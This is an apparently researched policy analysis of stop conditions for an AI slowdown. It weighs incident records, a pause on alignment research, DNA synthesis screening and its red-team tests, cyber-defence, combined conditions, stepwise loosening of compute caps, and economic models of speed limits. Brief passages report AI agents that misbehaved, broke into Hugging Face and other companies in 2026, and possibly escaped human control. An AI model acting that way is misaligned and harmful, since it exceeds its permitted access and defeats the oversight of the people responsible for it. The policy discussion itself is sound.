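Under the agreement Finke considers, companies could keep selling models as powerful as today's, so there would still be incidents to count. Courts and insurers already measure damages, although it may be unclear whether the AI system, its user, its owner or its manufacturer is responsible. Finke regards incidents as a sign that it is too early to relax the limits, but considers their absence only weak evidence that it is time.

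A year without a serious incident while limits are in force can be weak evidence that lifting them would be safe. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 30% chance that lifting the limits would be safe. If it would be, the probability of a year without a serious incident is 90%. If it wouldn't be, the probability is still 70%, because the limits keep the most dangerous models from being built. One such year raises the chance that lifting the limits is safe from 30% to only about 36%. Three such years raise it to about 48%, if each year counts as independent evidence.

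If the danger appears only in models stronger than the limits allow, years with few incidents provide no evidence that those models would be safe, because there would be just as few incidents if they were dangerous.

A year without serious incidents does provide some evidence about the models already in use. Finke suggests that incidents could help test whether controls against misuse work, which is one of the four conditions Scher and colleagues propose. An incident rule is better used as a veto on allowing stronger models. A serious incident would delay relaxing the restrictions, but a year without one would not be enough to trigger it.

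### Whether researchers can learn safety during a pause

Some critics of a pause doubt that researchers can learn to control advanced AI without building it. They compare a pause to trying to make jet airliners safe while people still fly propeller planes. PauseAI suggests using other technologies to make people more intelligent if alignment research stalls and even the larger training runs the group would approve are too dangerous.

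Others reply that researchers don't yet understand today's models, which still misbehave in ways nobody can fully explain, and that few people have worked on the theory of alignment. If research in these areas stalls, governments can still allow slightly stronger models later. This argument is convincing for the first years of a pause, but it weakens as researchers learn what they can from existing models.

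During the halt that Scher and colleagues propose, research would depend heavily on existing models. They would limit training to 10^24 operations, fewer than were used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025. People could keep using the AI they already have, so researchers could build their record of solved problems on models from before the halt and on smaller new ones. But they would have to rely on theory and extrapolation to conclude that their methods would also work on superintelligence. This helps explain why Scher and colleagues expect a long halt. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

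A much shorter pause might be enough if AI could do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues doubt this because the first AI systems with human-level ability may not be able to solve the problem quickly, and more capable ones would be more dangerous. People would also need to align these systems first, or get useful work out of them while they are misaligned. Bostrom expects safety to improve fastest just after such systems arrive. They disagree mainly about whether AI becomes very useful for alignment research before it becomes too dangerous to use. If it does, a pause at that level could be short and productive. Otherwise, the pause has to start earlier, and people have to do most of the alignment research themselves.

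Critics also ask how anyone would know that it is safe to end a pause. Supporters answer that companies that never pause face the same question, because they need to know that it is safe to build the next model. Supporters are right that the standard of evidence should be the same, since skipping a pause does not make a model safer.

Some supporters exaggerate when they go further and argue that the only evidence continued scaling adds is that everyone is still alive. Companies learned a lot from the agents that misbehaved in 2026. But companies learn such lessons in time only if dangerous behaviour first appears in models too weak to do great harm.

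When the evidence is unclear, the two policies also have different defaults: a company that is scaling builds the next model, while a company under a pause has to wait. A critic who believes nobody can ever establish safety therefore has a good argument against expecting a pause to end, but still needs a separate argument for building the next model.

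## Ending when society's defences are in place: DNA synthesis screening

A slowdown could also end when society can cope with the harm people could do with dangerous AI, even if the AI itself is no safer. Someone who uses AI to design a virus still has to obtain the genetic material. A slowdown meant to prevent attacks with such viruses could end once that material is hard for would-be attackers to get. Finke's broad condition of preparedness includes this kind of resilience as well as safety research.

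DNA synthesis screening illustrates how a resilience condition would work. Its prominent supporters want it for its own sake. In June 2026 the heads of several AI companies joined scientists and DNA makers in calling for mandatory screening in the United States, in an open letter that the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, helped organise. The letter, FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), doesn't mention slowing AI and says that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI".

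### What screening checks

Laboratories order synthetic DNA online from suppliers that make and ship it. Suppliers that screen orders compare each sequence with a database of known pathogens and toxins. If a sequence looks dangerous, the supplier investigates the customer, their institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Jason Gammack, who runs a DNA company, explains this process in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. The June signatories also want suppliers to keep records so that investigators can trace a threat that gets past screening.

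Checking sequences is cheap, and free tools exist. Checking customers costs more, because someone has to look up their publications, employers and any sanctions against them. According to IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), human review costs about $14 per customer, while an AI-assisted check costs $1.18 and is at least as accurate. A typical gene order costs $70 to $210, so human review adds 7% to 20% to the price, and the AI-assisted check adds less than 2%.

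IFP wrote the guide with staff of Sentinel Bio, a funder of biosecurity work. Sentinel's staff had spent several months comparing more than 200 points at which someone could interrupt a biological attack, and considered synthetic DNA the most promising. Almost every way of engineering a pandemic virus requires it, and an order for DNA reveals far more about a customer's intentions than an order for pipettes. The market is also concentrated, with roughly 200 companies worldwide making gene-length DNA.

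### Why AI raises the stakes

Few people have had the knowledge to make a biological weapon, but AI may give it to more people. The June signatories note that AI systems now outperform PhD virologists on questions about laboratory procedures in the virologists' own fields, though they call the evidence about present threats "genuinely mixed".

The best experiment that IFP describes supports this caution. Researchers observed 153 biology novices in a laboratory for eight weeks and gave some of them access to mid-2025 AI models. The models gave no substantial help with the full set of tasks needed to make a virus, but novices with access did better than those without on 16 of 17 individual tasks. IFP expects later models to help more, and models have improved a great deal since then.

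AI also helps people design viruses. In August 2026, researchers published the genomes of 16 working viruses designed by AI, according to the Hindustan Times article *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. These viruses infect only bacteria and could lead to new treatments. But checking DNA orders becomes more valuable as viruses become easier to design.

IFP sees screening as a stopgap that gives people time to prepare better defences, such as vaccines, antibody treatments and protective equipment. A slowdown that ended once screening was in place would therefore only have provided time to set up another stopgap. The drafters could instead make the slowdown last until the better defences are ready, which would also protect people against a virus taken from a natural sample. Preparing those defences would probably take years. The COVID-19 vaccine rollout was the fastest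 in history, yet poor countries waited more than two years for adequate coverage.

### Laws in the main producing countries

The drafters could judge whether screening is "widely implemented" by counting screening laws, screened orders, successful tests or DNA synthesis machines with safeguards. The slowdown could end at a different time depending on which measure they chose.

Laws are the easiest to check, because anyone can look up whether a country has one. By IFP's count, 33% of the companies that make gene-length DNA are in China, 25% in the United States and 11% in the European Union. In late November 2026, none of the three had a law that required all its suppliers to screen.

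The United States had come closest. On 5 November the White House issued a national policy under which anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and synthesis machines from approved suppliers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA), verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A buyer that breaks the rules can lose its funding at once and be barred from federal money for up to five years.

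The policy is stricter than the 2024 framework it replaces, under which suppliers vouched for themselves. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, will now set standards and test both the screening systems and the suppliers. But the policy doesn't cover privately funded buyers. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that 25% of American research on human pathogens receives no federal funding. NTI adds that a later administration can revise the policy, and that NIST's duties depend on its budget.

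Congress could close the gap. The Senate bill, S. 3741, would direct the Secretary of Commerce to make gene suppliers screen all orders and customers (National Law Review, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, 2026), and the House has its own bill. The June signatories had asked Congress to act in its current session, but by mid-November NTI was hoping for a combined law early in the next one.

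The table compares the American position with those of other governments. The entries for Europe, Britain, New Zealand and China are based mainly on *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026).

| Place | Position in 2026 | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| United States | National policy issued in November, in full force from October 2027; bills before both houses of Congress | Buyers with federal life sciences funding, and suppliers that want to sell to them |
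| European Union | Proposed Biotech Act with mandatory screening and fines of up to 5% of global revenue; adoption expected in 2027 | Nobody yet |
| United Kingdom | Official guidance since October 2024; IFP reports that the government has made mandatory screening a priority | Nobody; the guidance is voluntary |
| New Zealand | Bill with mandatory screening, stalled over its rules on genetic modification | Nobody yet |
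| China | No national screening policy, though large suppliers such as BGI say they screen | Nobody |

A condition that required only a national policy in the United States would have been met on 5 November. It could take years to meet one that required laws covering every supplier in all three main producing areas. President Trump ordered the American policy in May 2025 and set a deadline of 90 days, but the government took 18 months to publish it and will take another 11 to bring it fully into force. A slowdown that started on the day of the order would have lasted 18 months if it ended when the policy was published, or 29 months if it ended when the policy was fully in force.

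Screening laws in China, the United States and the EU would lead 69% of suppliers of gene-length DNA to screen if everyone complied. IFP's 2030 target, set for DNA security rather than AI, is for more than 80% of companies to screen. To reach 80%, about a third of suppliers elsewhere would have to screen. If only nine in ten suppliers subject to the laws complied, nearly three-fifths of those elsewhere would have to screen.

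A slowdown that ended when a screening law passed would also have the same weakness as the gain-of-function pause, which ended once a rule existed, whether or not the rule reduced the risk.

### The share of orders screened

A government could instead measure what suppliers do, but the result depends heavily on what it counts. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, report that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers (about 10%) have a screening system that outsiders can identify. The true share could be much higher, because some of the remaining suppliers may screen without saying so, and the paper's total is more than three times IFP's count of suppliers of gene-length DNA.

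The share of orders that are screened is probably higher than the share of suppliers that screen, because by 2024 large suppliers commonly screened orders, while small ones did so inconsistently. Mehta and Hopkins think American rules alone could reduce the risk from roughly half of the world's orders. American buyers account for 30% to 40% of purchases, and foreign suppliers that want to sell to them also have to comply.

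The share of orders that are screened can make protection look better than it is. Suppose ten big companies receive 90% of all orders and screen every one, while 190 small companies receive the rest and don't screen. A government could truthfully report that 90% of orders are screened, even though someone who picks a company at random has a 95% chance of finding one that doesn't screen. Most orders come from ordinary scientists who have no reason to avoid the big companies, so their orders are little guide to where an attacker would go.

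Measuring adoption can weaken screening if the published results are too detailed. IFP wants attackers to be unsure which suppliers screen, and warns that a public list of those that do would show attackers whom to avoid. Yet the new American policy includes a public list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, because grant holders need to know where they may buy. A stop condition needs only the share of suppliers that screen, so inspectors could publish that figure and keep the names of those that don't confidential, though rival governments would then have to trust the inspectors.

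### Results of independent tests

Researchers can check whether screening works with a red-team test, in which they pose as customers and order something that a supplier should refuse. Zakaria and colleagues cite a study in which 36 of 38 suppliers shipped worrying material to a fictitious organisation that had no laboratory. The 36 included 12 of the 13 members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, the industry group whose members promise to screen.

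This is strong evidence against counting promises. Red-team studies have their own problems, and IFP says the method of one from 2025 drew heated debate. But IFP also says several unpublished studies, done with extensive industry and government involvement, support the conclusion that screening across the industry is inadequate.

IFP's target is for 90% of suppliers to correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. To use this as a stop condition, the drafters would have to specify who chooses the test orders and whether suppliers know when to expect them. A supplier that recognises the tests could pass them all and still miss a real attacker. The drafters would also need an agreed list of dangerous sequences. No government had issued a sufficiently detailed one by June 2026, though a voluntary consortium had classified more than 1.1 million sequences.

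### Benchtop machines

A benchtop synthesiser prints DNA inside the buyer's own laboratory, so no supplier sees the order. If these machines become common, people could use them to avoid screening even in a country that screens every mail order. Few exist today, but they are likely to spread and to make longer sequences.

American health officials had already recommended that manufacturers of these machines check sequences before synthesis and verify their customers, according to *synthetic nucleic acid screening* from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office. The November policy goes further by requiring any machine that a federally funded laboratory buys to block jobs that an approved screening system hasn't authorised. It also requires NIST to verify the conditions for limited offline use.

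Rules requiring screening on new machines don't affect those already in use. Suppose laboratories own 1,000 machines without screening and buy 500 with it each year. If nobody replaces the old machines, only half of all machines will have screening after two years, and 75% after six. All new machines would therefore have screening long before most machines did. IFP thinks it is far easier to work with manufacturers now than to alter thousands of machines later.

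A condition that includes benchtop machines might also take a long time to meet because so few people work on securing them. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian wrote in November, in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026), that as far as they could tell, nobody worked on this full time. Their employer, Sentinel Bio, is looking for someone to fund.

### Why average coverage misleads

Suppose 90% of suppliers screen, and those that screen always catch a dangerous order. An attacker who places one order with a randomly chosen supplier meets one that doesn't screen 10% of the time. If the attacker places five independent orders, the chance that at least one goes to such a supplier is

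1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

To keep this chance below 5%, about 99% of suppliers would have to screen.

The calculation assumes that the attacker chooses suppliers at random and can keep trying. An attacker who knows which suppliers don't screen succeeds at the first attempt, however high the average is. But a supplier that catches the first order may report it to the police, which may prevent a second.

Experts draw opposite conclusions from this. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* warns that a single poorly regulated supplier can become a loophole that defeats screening for everyone. IFP thinks this view is mistaken because it considers only whether suppliers block an order, when screening also deters people who fear being caught and helps the police find those who try to order dangerous DNA.

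IFP compares screening to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that lets police track stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced it, even though fewer than 2% of cars had one, because thieves couldn't tell which cars did. This supports the idea that screening would deter attackers, but only up to a point, because a car thief steals repeatedly and is likely to pick a protected car eventually, whereas someone planning an attack may need to succeed only once. An attacker who expects to die may also not fear the police.

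IFP worked with the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande on a model that includes these effects. In the model, an attacker may give up before ordering, find a supplier that doesn't screen, be caught, or try again after a refusal. They found that raising screening coverage from 10% to 20% achieves almost nothing, but the benefit grows quickly above 50% to 60%.

A simpler version shows why. Let c be the share of suppliers that screen, d the chance that screening catches a dangerous order, and q the chance that being caught stops the attacker for good. If the attacker chooses suppliers at random and keeps trying until stopped, the chance of eventually getting the material is

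(1 − cd) / (1 − cd(1 − q)).

The table uses invented values of 90% for d and 50% for q.

| Suppliers that screen | Chance of catching one order | Chance that the attacker eventually succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 95% |
| 20% | 18% | 90% |
| 50% | 45% | 71% |
| 80% | 72% | 44% |
| 90% | 81% | 32% |
| 100% | 90% | 18% |

Raising coverage from 10% to 20% lowers the attacker's chances of success by 5 percentage points, while raising it from 80% to 90% lowers them by 12. So partial coverage is worth having, and 80% is not a special threshold, as IFP itself says. But at 80% coverage, an attacker who starts ordering still succeeds 44% of the time. Much of the protection at that level has to come from deterring people from ordering at all, and it is hard to measure how many have been deterred.

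What happens after a supplier refuses an order matters as much as coverage. At 80% coverage, the attacker succeeds about 80% of the time if being caught stops only one attacker in ten, and about 30% of the time if it stops nine in ten. A stop condition that counted only the suppliers that screen would miss this, so its drafters should also ask whether suppliers report the attempts they catch and whether anyone investigates.

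### When the lists fall behind

Most screening systems compare an order with sequences already known to be dangerous. Gammack warns that this becomes less reliable as AI learns to redesign a sequence while keeping its function. In October 2025, a study in *Science* found that some proteins redesigned by AI got past screening software in computer tests. Companies had shipped fixes before the paper appeared.

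The study doesn't show that anyone could have used those designs. The researchers made nothing dangerous, and IFP reports that a few harmless proteins redesigned in a similar way did not reliably keep working. For now, IFP considers it more urgent to get suppliers to screen at all, because an attacker can order from one that doesn't. But Zakaria and colleagues cite later tests in which the updated software still varied in how well it recognised redesigned material.

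By November, Monrad and colleagues, who have championed screening for years, gave a more worried assessment of it than IFP's guide had in June. They wrote that, because of advances over the previous six months, screening gene-length orders was no longer enough by itself, and that many screening procedures might be inadequate against AI agents without further fixes. They are optimistic about better methods, but concede that screening could one day prove less robust than they had hoped, in which case they would give it lower priority.

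This means governments can meet the stop condition and later fall short of it without changing anything. Suppose 80% of suppliers keep screening, but the chance of catching a dangerous order falls from 90% to 60% because AI has improved. In the simple model, the attacker's chance of success rises from 44% to 68%. Ending the slowdown would make this more likely, since faster AI progress would put the lists out of date sooner.

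Official review periods look slow by comparison. The American policy calls for a review at least every four years, while NTI wants binding rules that officials review every two years. A stop condition could require suppliers to pass new tests that include designs by the newest AI models, even unreleased ones. This would make the condition more accurate, and AI companies would have to share those models with the testers.

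### What the condition gets right

Despite these difficulties, DNA screening has practical advantages over waiting until experts judge AI safe. Legislators can require it, inspectors can check compliance by placing test orders, and nobody has to solve alignment first. IFP cites an estimate that mandatory screening in the UK would bring society £3.50 in benefits for every £1 it costs, so governments have a good reason to adopt it with or without an AI slowdown.

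ChinaTalk argues that screening suits talks between the United States and China because it is narrow, relatively easy to verify and places little burden on AI developers. That last advantage would partly disappear if ending a slowdown depended on screening, because AI developers would lose time if DNA makers were late to adopt it.

The same delay would give AI companies more reason to lobby for the screening law and pay for the work, because they could resume faster development once screening is in place. Their leaders have already signed a letter in favour of screening. The field is small enough for their help to matter. IFP counts fewer than 50 people worldwide who work full time on DNA synthesis security, and wants five times as many. AI companies could also give small suppliers the AI-assisted customer checks that make screening affordable.

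AI companies would want the condition to be met, and the easiest way to meet it is to choose a weak definition. An AI company would prefer "the United States has a policy" to "90% of suppliers pass unannounced tests". The drafters would therefore have to settle the definition before the slowdown starts. A reasonable version would require laws that cover all suppliers in the main producing countries, a high pass rate in tests that suppliers can't predict, reporting of flagged orders, and safeguards on most benchtop machines in use. The share of orders screened would be the least useful measure, because it reflects ordinary customers.

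People who fear AI now have good reason to support DNA synthesis screening. If screening ended the slowdown, those who want the slowdown to continue might hesitate to support screening, or insist on a version so strict that no legislature would pass it. The June signatories describe "a wide range of views on how to approach AI policy", and tying screening to the dispute about a slowdown could split them. A delay in screening would leave everyone less protected, including against attackers who don't use AI.

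The condition also gives power to governments that may not be slowing down themselves. If it requires a Chinese law, China can prolong an American slowdown by not passing one.

### One route to one risk

Screening makes it harder to start a pandemic by building a pathogen from ordered DNA. Someone who already has a live pathogen doesn't need to build one, and IFP considers securing live pathogens comparably important. Christine Wormuth, president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, signed the June letter but also wrote that screening should be one layer of defence among several.

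Screening does nothing about an AI system that escapes human control and harms people by means other than synthetic DNA. It would not have stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July, because they didn't order DNA. It also doesn't help a company defend its computers, or help a worker whose job AI has taken.

As an invented example, suppose the next generation of AI models carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, with two percentage points from viruses built with ordered DNA and eight from everything else. If screening prevents 60% of the virus risk, the total falls to 8.8%, so the slowdown would end with almost nine-tenths of the risk remaining. Someone who thinks engineered viruses account for most of the danger might instead assign eight points to them and two to everything else, in which case the same screening would lower the total to 5.2%.

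By Finke's criterion of accuracy, then, DNA screening is a poor condition for ending a general slowdown.

### Limiting all AI or only biological abilities

A limit on only the biological abilities of AI would fit this condition better than a general slowdown. If the danger is that AI will help people make viruses, governments could hold back those abilities until screening is in place. A company building a better coding assistant would not have to wait for DNA suppliers in another country to start screening.

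Wormuth recommends managed access, and Zakaria and colleagues mention calls to check who uses the most capable biological AI tools. A government could require these checks while screening is weak and relax them as it improves. The condition and the limit would then address the same risk, and relaxing the checks too early or too late would do less harm because the limit affects fewer people.

General AI models, as well as specialised tools, can help with biology. The models that write software can also answer questions about laboratory work, and improving their reasoning probably improves those answers too. Companies can filter dangerous answers, but even the best filters sometimes fail. Filters help even less when a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then run the model without them. ChinaTalk says this makes China's AI industry, which publishes more of its models, harder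 to govern through model safeguards.

The case for limiting general AI depends on whether companies can separate biological abilities from the rest. If they can, a general slowdown that lasts until DNA screening is in place would restrict far more AI development than necessary. If they can't, a general limit may be the only effective one, but it would be justified only in keeping AI below the level at which it gives an attacker real help. The experiment with novices suggests that models from mid-2025 had not clearly reached that level, and governments would need a similar experiment to judge whether current models have. A ban on publishing the weights of models with strong biological abilities is an intermediate option. It could end when screening is in place, and companies could keep improving their models in the meantime.

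### Comparison with a cyber-defence condition

A slowdown could instead end when the owners of important computer systems can fix weaknesses faster than AI helps attackers exploit them. This would address a danger that had already appeared in 2026, when AI agents broke into real companies. It would be harder to achieve by law than DNA screening, which depends on the 200 or so companies that make gene-length DNA. Hospitals, banks, power companies and millions of others would each have to install fixes, and an attacker can look for the slowest.

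Progress in cyber-defence would be easier to observe than progress in DNA synthesis screening. IFP knows of no case in which someone has used synthetic DNA to make a biological weapon, so governments have to judge screening by tests. Cyber attacks happen all the time, and investigators can measure how many succeed and how long fixes take. If AI finds a new weakness in one day and hospitals take 30 days to install the fix, attackers have 29 days to exploit the weakness. A condition could require that gap to fall below, say, two days for critical systems. But the gap depends on the attackers' AI as well as the hospitals' speed, so a stronger model could widen it again within weeks.

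The two conditions also differ in how much the defenders need frontier AI. A DNA supplier can screen orders with existing tools, and a slowdown gives it time to adopt them. Software owners may need the strongest models to find weaknesses in their software before attackers do. A slowdown that prevents companies from building those models holds back defence as well as attack. Giving defenders a new model some months before everyone else may help cyber-defence more than a slowdown would. This delays the model's wider release without slowing the growth of capabilities.

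## Combining conditions and loosening limits in steps

No single stop condition covers every danger, so the drafters of a slowdown will probably want several. They then have to decide whether the limits end only when all the conditions hold or as soon as one does.

### Requiring all conditions or any one

If three independent conditions each have a 60% chance of holding within five years, there is about a 22% chance (0.6³) that all three will hold by then and about a 94% chance (1 − 0.4³) that at least one will.

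If all the conditions for starting or ending a slowdown must hold, the change may come too late or never, whereas if any one is enough, it may come too early. Someone who mainly fears AI will therefore want any one condition to be enough to start the slowdown, but all of them to be required to end it. Someone who mainly fears losing AI's benefits will want the opposite.

The gap between 22% and 94% shrinks if the conditions depend on each other. Three conditions that all need the same legislature to act will tend to be met or missed together. If they always were, both chances would be 60%.

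Combining conditions also changes how much we can learn from them. In the earlier example, lifting the limits would be safe in 300 of 1,000 cases, and a condition held in 90% of the safe cases and 20% of the unsafe ones. The table adds two more conditions that are equally accurate and whose errors are independent.

| Limits end when | Cases in which they end | Of these, safe | Ended too early | Kept needlessly |
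|---|---|---|---|---|
| The single condition holds | 410 | 66% | 140 | 30 |
| All three hold | 224 | 98% | 6 | 81 |
| At least two of the three hold | 364 | 80% | 73 | 8 |
| Any one of the three holds | 641 | 47% | 342 | Fewer than 1 |

Requiring two out of three conditions to be met produces fewer false positives and fewer false negatives than relying on a single condition. But this advantage depends on the conditions' errors being independent. If all three rely on test results from the same company, one trick could satisfy them all.

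A majority rule makes sense when the conditions are different measurements of the same thing, such as several estimates of how much AI speeds up research. It makes much less sense when each condition covers a different danger, because good DNA screening doesn't compensate for unsolved alignment. Finke considers none of his conditions for preparedness sufficient by itself, which is an argument for requiring several. Requiring several makes the slowdown longer, however. Scher and colleagues suggest four conditions for ending their halt, and if each had an independent 60% chance of holding within a given period, the chance of all four holding would be only 13%.

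### One limit for each risk

Drafters can avoid part of this choice by giving each risk its own limit and its own stop condition. With three limits and the same 60% chances, there is a 94% chance that at least one limit will have been lifted after five years, and on average 1.8 will have been. If the three limits are instead a single package that depends on all three conditions, there is a 78% chance that none will have been lifted.

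Felipecalerof matches the type of limit to how the harm grows. If harm could jump suddenly at some level of capability, as with misalignment or catastrophic misuse, he prefers a hard cap on each company's research compute. For harms that grow smoothly, where society mainly needs time to adapt, he would tax research compute below the cap, at a rate that rises with the amount used. A tax lets the most valuable work continue. It also loosens by itself, because companies become willing to pay more as AI becomes more useful. This releases some of the overhang, but officials have to keep raising the tax for it to stay effective.

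Unemployment gets a separate limit, since it depends on how widely businesses use AI. Felipecalerof proposes a tax on the use of AI that rises with the system's capability, on the assumption that more capable systems replace workers while weaker ones mostly help them. If there is evidence that job losses depend on the amount of AI in use rather than its capability, a flat tax is better, and if there is evidence that AI isn't replacing workers, there is no reason for either tax. The tax can't be very high, because businesses could switch to running models with public weights themselves.

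Separate limits work less well when they restrict the same activity. For example, a government might lift its limit on biological abilities but keep a general cap on computing power because of concerns about misalignment. Companies would gain little from this, so they would have less reason to help meet the biological condition.

In principle, a limit can fit its risk so closely that it needs no stop condition. Finke gives the example of an international ban on systems that can copy themselves without human help or carry out cyber attacks of a certain severity. A safe system would never fall under such a ban. But nobody has yet defined such capabilities in a way that companies couldn't game, so he thinks it more promising to limit something easier to verify and write conditions for relaxing the limit.

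### Loosening in steps

Finke expects an agreement to end through a series of increases in the permitted training compute. This avoids the jump that would follow if all limits ended at once. Suppose that after a long slowdown, companies could afford training runs 32 times the permitted size, and that the size they can afford doubles every year. If the cap quadruples every six months, it catches up with what companies can afford at the fourth increase, after two years. The cap never rises more than fourfold at once, and officials can examine the new models before each increase.

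To close the gap, the cap has to rise faster than what companies can afford. If the cap in this example only doubled each year, the gap would stay at 32 times. Under any schedule, models improve faster than the cap rises, because methods improve too.

A fixed schedule is easy to plan around, but it loosens the limits whether or not anyone has made AI safer. Felipecalerof proposes letting companies earn part of the increase. A company's research allowance would grow when it had an approved safety case showing that it could manage faster progress, so safety work would directly allow it to do more capability research. A separate cap on single training runs would prevent the company from using its whole allowance on one very large model.

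This is a strong incentive, and it rewards each company for its own work. The weak point is the approval, since companies will press for it. They may also disguise research as something else. Felipecalerof suggests a rough check that subtracts the compute serving customers from the company's total, but a dishonest company could label research as customer use. The drafters should also say what happens when an approved safety case turns out to be wrong, as OpenAI's did in September. The simplest rule would return the company to its previous allowance until it has a new safety case.

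The AI Futures Project would instead adjust each company's compute shares according to measured capability. The government could reduce the share for capability research if models improved faster than intended, and raise it if they improved more slowly. This control is weaker than it looks because discoveries made in safety research also advance capabilities. In the group's modelling, capability research gets 5% of compute, and those discoveries add as much progress as another 5% would. Halving the capability research share would therefore cut the effective total by only a quarter, from 10% to 7.5%.

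The group would also phase in the safety share, starting at about 5% so that little would be lost if companies spent all of it on capabilities. Auditors would adjust the publication rules until the work produced safety progress without too much capability progress. The share would rise to about 25% only after that.

Limits can also tighten in steps. The forum post *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* proposes a minimum gap between a company's frontier releases, which grows by two weeks after each release until it reaches an agreed ceiling. Release dates are public, so anyone can check them. But if the gap starts at six weeks and the ceiling is 24 weeks, the gap reaches the ceiling only after a company's ninth release, about 2.4 years after the start. Companies could also keep improving unreleased models under this rule.

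These designs differ in what they leave uncertain. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* points out that fixed compute shares determine when each level of capability arrives, but the danger then depends on how productive safety research turns out to be. A ceiling on risk fixes the danger and lets the delay vary. Steps for loosening limits differ in the same way. A scheduled increase takes effect on time even if safety research has failed, whereas one that depends on safety cases may not take effect for years.

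### A speed limit that responds to evidence

Economists have studied how a regulator should loosen limits while people are still learning about a technology. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish learning by doing, where people scale the technology up and see what happens, from learning by waiting, which helps because some effects only become visible with time. Scaling up is risky because nobody can undo it, while waiting delays the benefits.

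In the model, one firm chooses how far to scale up a technology that is either good or bad. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, but its interests differ from society's because it feels less of the harm or captures more of the gains. For example, society might gain 10 if the technology is good and lose 10 if it is bad, while the firm gains 10 or loses 4. If the chance that it is good is 40%, society's expected loss is 2 and the firm's expected gain is 1.6, so the firm goes ahead when it shouldn't.

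The regulator sets the cap for each date at the level to which it would scale up the technology if it controlled everything and had only its own information. The firm may not exceed the cap and pays nothing as long as it stays below it. The cap rises as the regulator gets good news and stays where it is after bad news.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule gives a better guarantee in the worst case, whatever the firm knows and however little it cares about harm. This is mainly because the firm is always more eager than society to move fast. If it chooses to go slower than the cap, it must have seen something worrying or expect to learn something important soon, and society also gains from its caution.

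They also prove that, if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, this is the only such rule the regulator never has reason to abandon later. That is an advantage in regulating AI, since governments find it hard to bind their successors. Both results still hold if waiting also gives people time to make a bad technology safe.

This supports limits that move with the evidence over limits that end on a set date. It also fits felipecalerof's mixture of a cap and a tax fairly well, because *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) found that a fixed tax on risky research combined with a hard quota on experiments gives the best worst-case guarantee in a related model. But neither result establishes how high the cap should be. The speed-limit model has only one firm, so it leaves out any race between firms. It also assumes that the regulator can observe how far the technology has advanced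 and that the firm can't tamper with the regulator's evidence, though for frontier AI much of that evidence comes from the companies.

### Adopting AI while society learns about harm

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how quickly different sectors of the economy should adopt a new technology that might lead to a disaster. The new technology grows faster than the old one, but if the disaster happens, some sectors won't be able to switch back. The more capable the technology has become by then, the greater the damage.

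Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that there won't be one. If μ is the probability that a disaster is coming and λ is the yearly rate at which it would then arrive, μ falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ). For example, if μ starts at 20% and λ is 5%, μ falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40.

The best policy is to adopt the new technology gradually, starting with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage. Adoption typically starts slowly and speeds up once people are fairly sure the technology is safe. In one example, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster.

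A technology that would bring faster growth should spread more slowly only when the possible damage is large, for two reasons. Faster growth makes a disaster more harmful, and it makes the distant future so valuable that a short delay matters little in comparison. In sectors where the technology would still produce more than it destroys, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, firms adopt a technology too early because they bear only part of the damage it causes. A separate tax on each sector's use could correct this exactly, but the government would need to know the damage in each sector. A single tax for all sectors slows adoption without changing the order in which sectors adopt, so the most dangerous sectors could still go first if they are the most profitable. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore also consider banning the technology in the most dangerous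 sectors until a set date and leaving the rest free. They show that, in their model, some version of this rule is always better than no regulation.

The figures of 40 and 60 years are illustrations, and Acemoglu and Lensman urge caution about their conclusions. They assume that society doesn't mind risk for its own sake and that people learn about the danger equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. If people learn from early use, trying AI in a few sectors first becomes more attractive. The model's biggest gap for a slowdown of frontier AI is that its technology improves at the same rate however few sectors adopt it. The model therefore supports opening sectors to AI one at a time, but it doesn't show that companies should build stronger AI systems more slowly.

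### Reimposing a limit

A condition that has been met can later fail, for instance when AI learns to redesign dangerous DNA so that screening misses it. Felipecalerof warns that a new critical window may open after people have passed safely through the first. The rules therefore need a way to bring limits back.

The risk level that brings a limit back should be different from the level that lifts it. Suppose a limit applies whenever assessors put a company's risk above 1% a month and ends whenever they put it below. If the true risk is exactly 1% and the monthly estimates fall above or below it at random, half the time each, the limit would be imposed or lifted about six times a year although the risk had not changed.

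If the limit ends only when the estimate falls below 0.7% and returns only when it rises above 1.3%, the limit changes much less often, averaging less than once a year if the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. Someone who thinks 1% is the most anyone should tolerate could keep the same gap and lower both levels, so that the limit ends below 0.4% and returns above 1%.

The drawback is that companies with the same risk may face different rules. At a risk of 0.7%, a company already subject to the limit remains subject to it, while a company that has never reached 1% does not face it. The first company will complain, with some justification. But a limit that switched on and off every two months would be worse for both, because neither could plan a training run longer than that.

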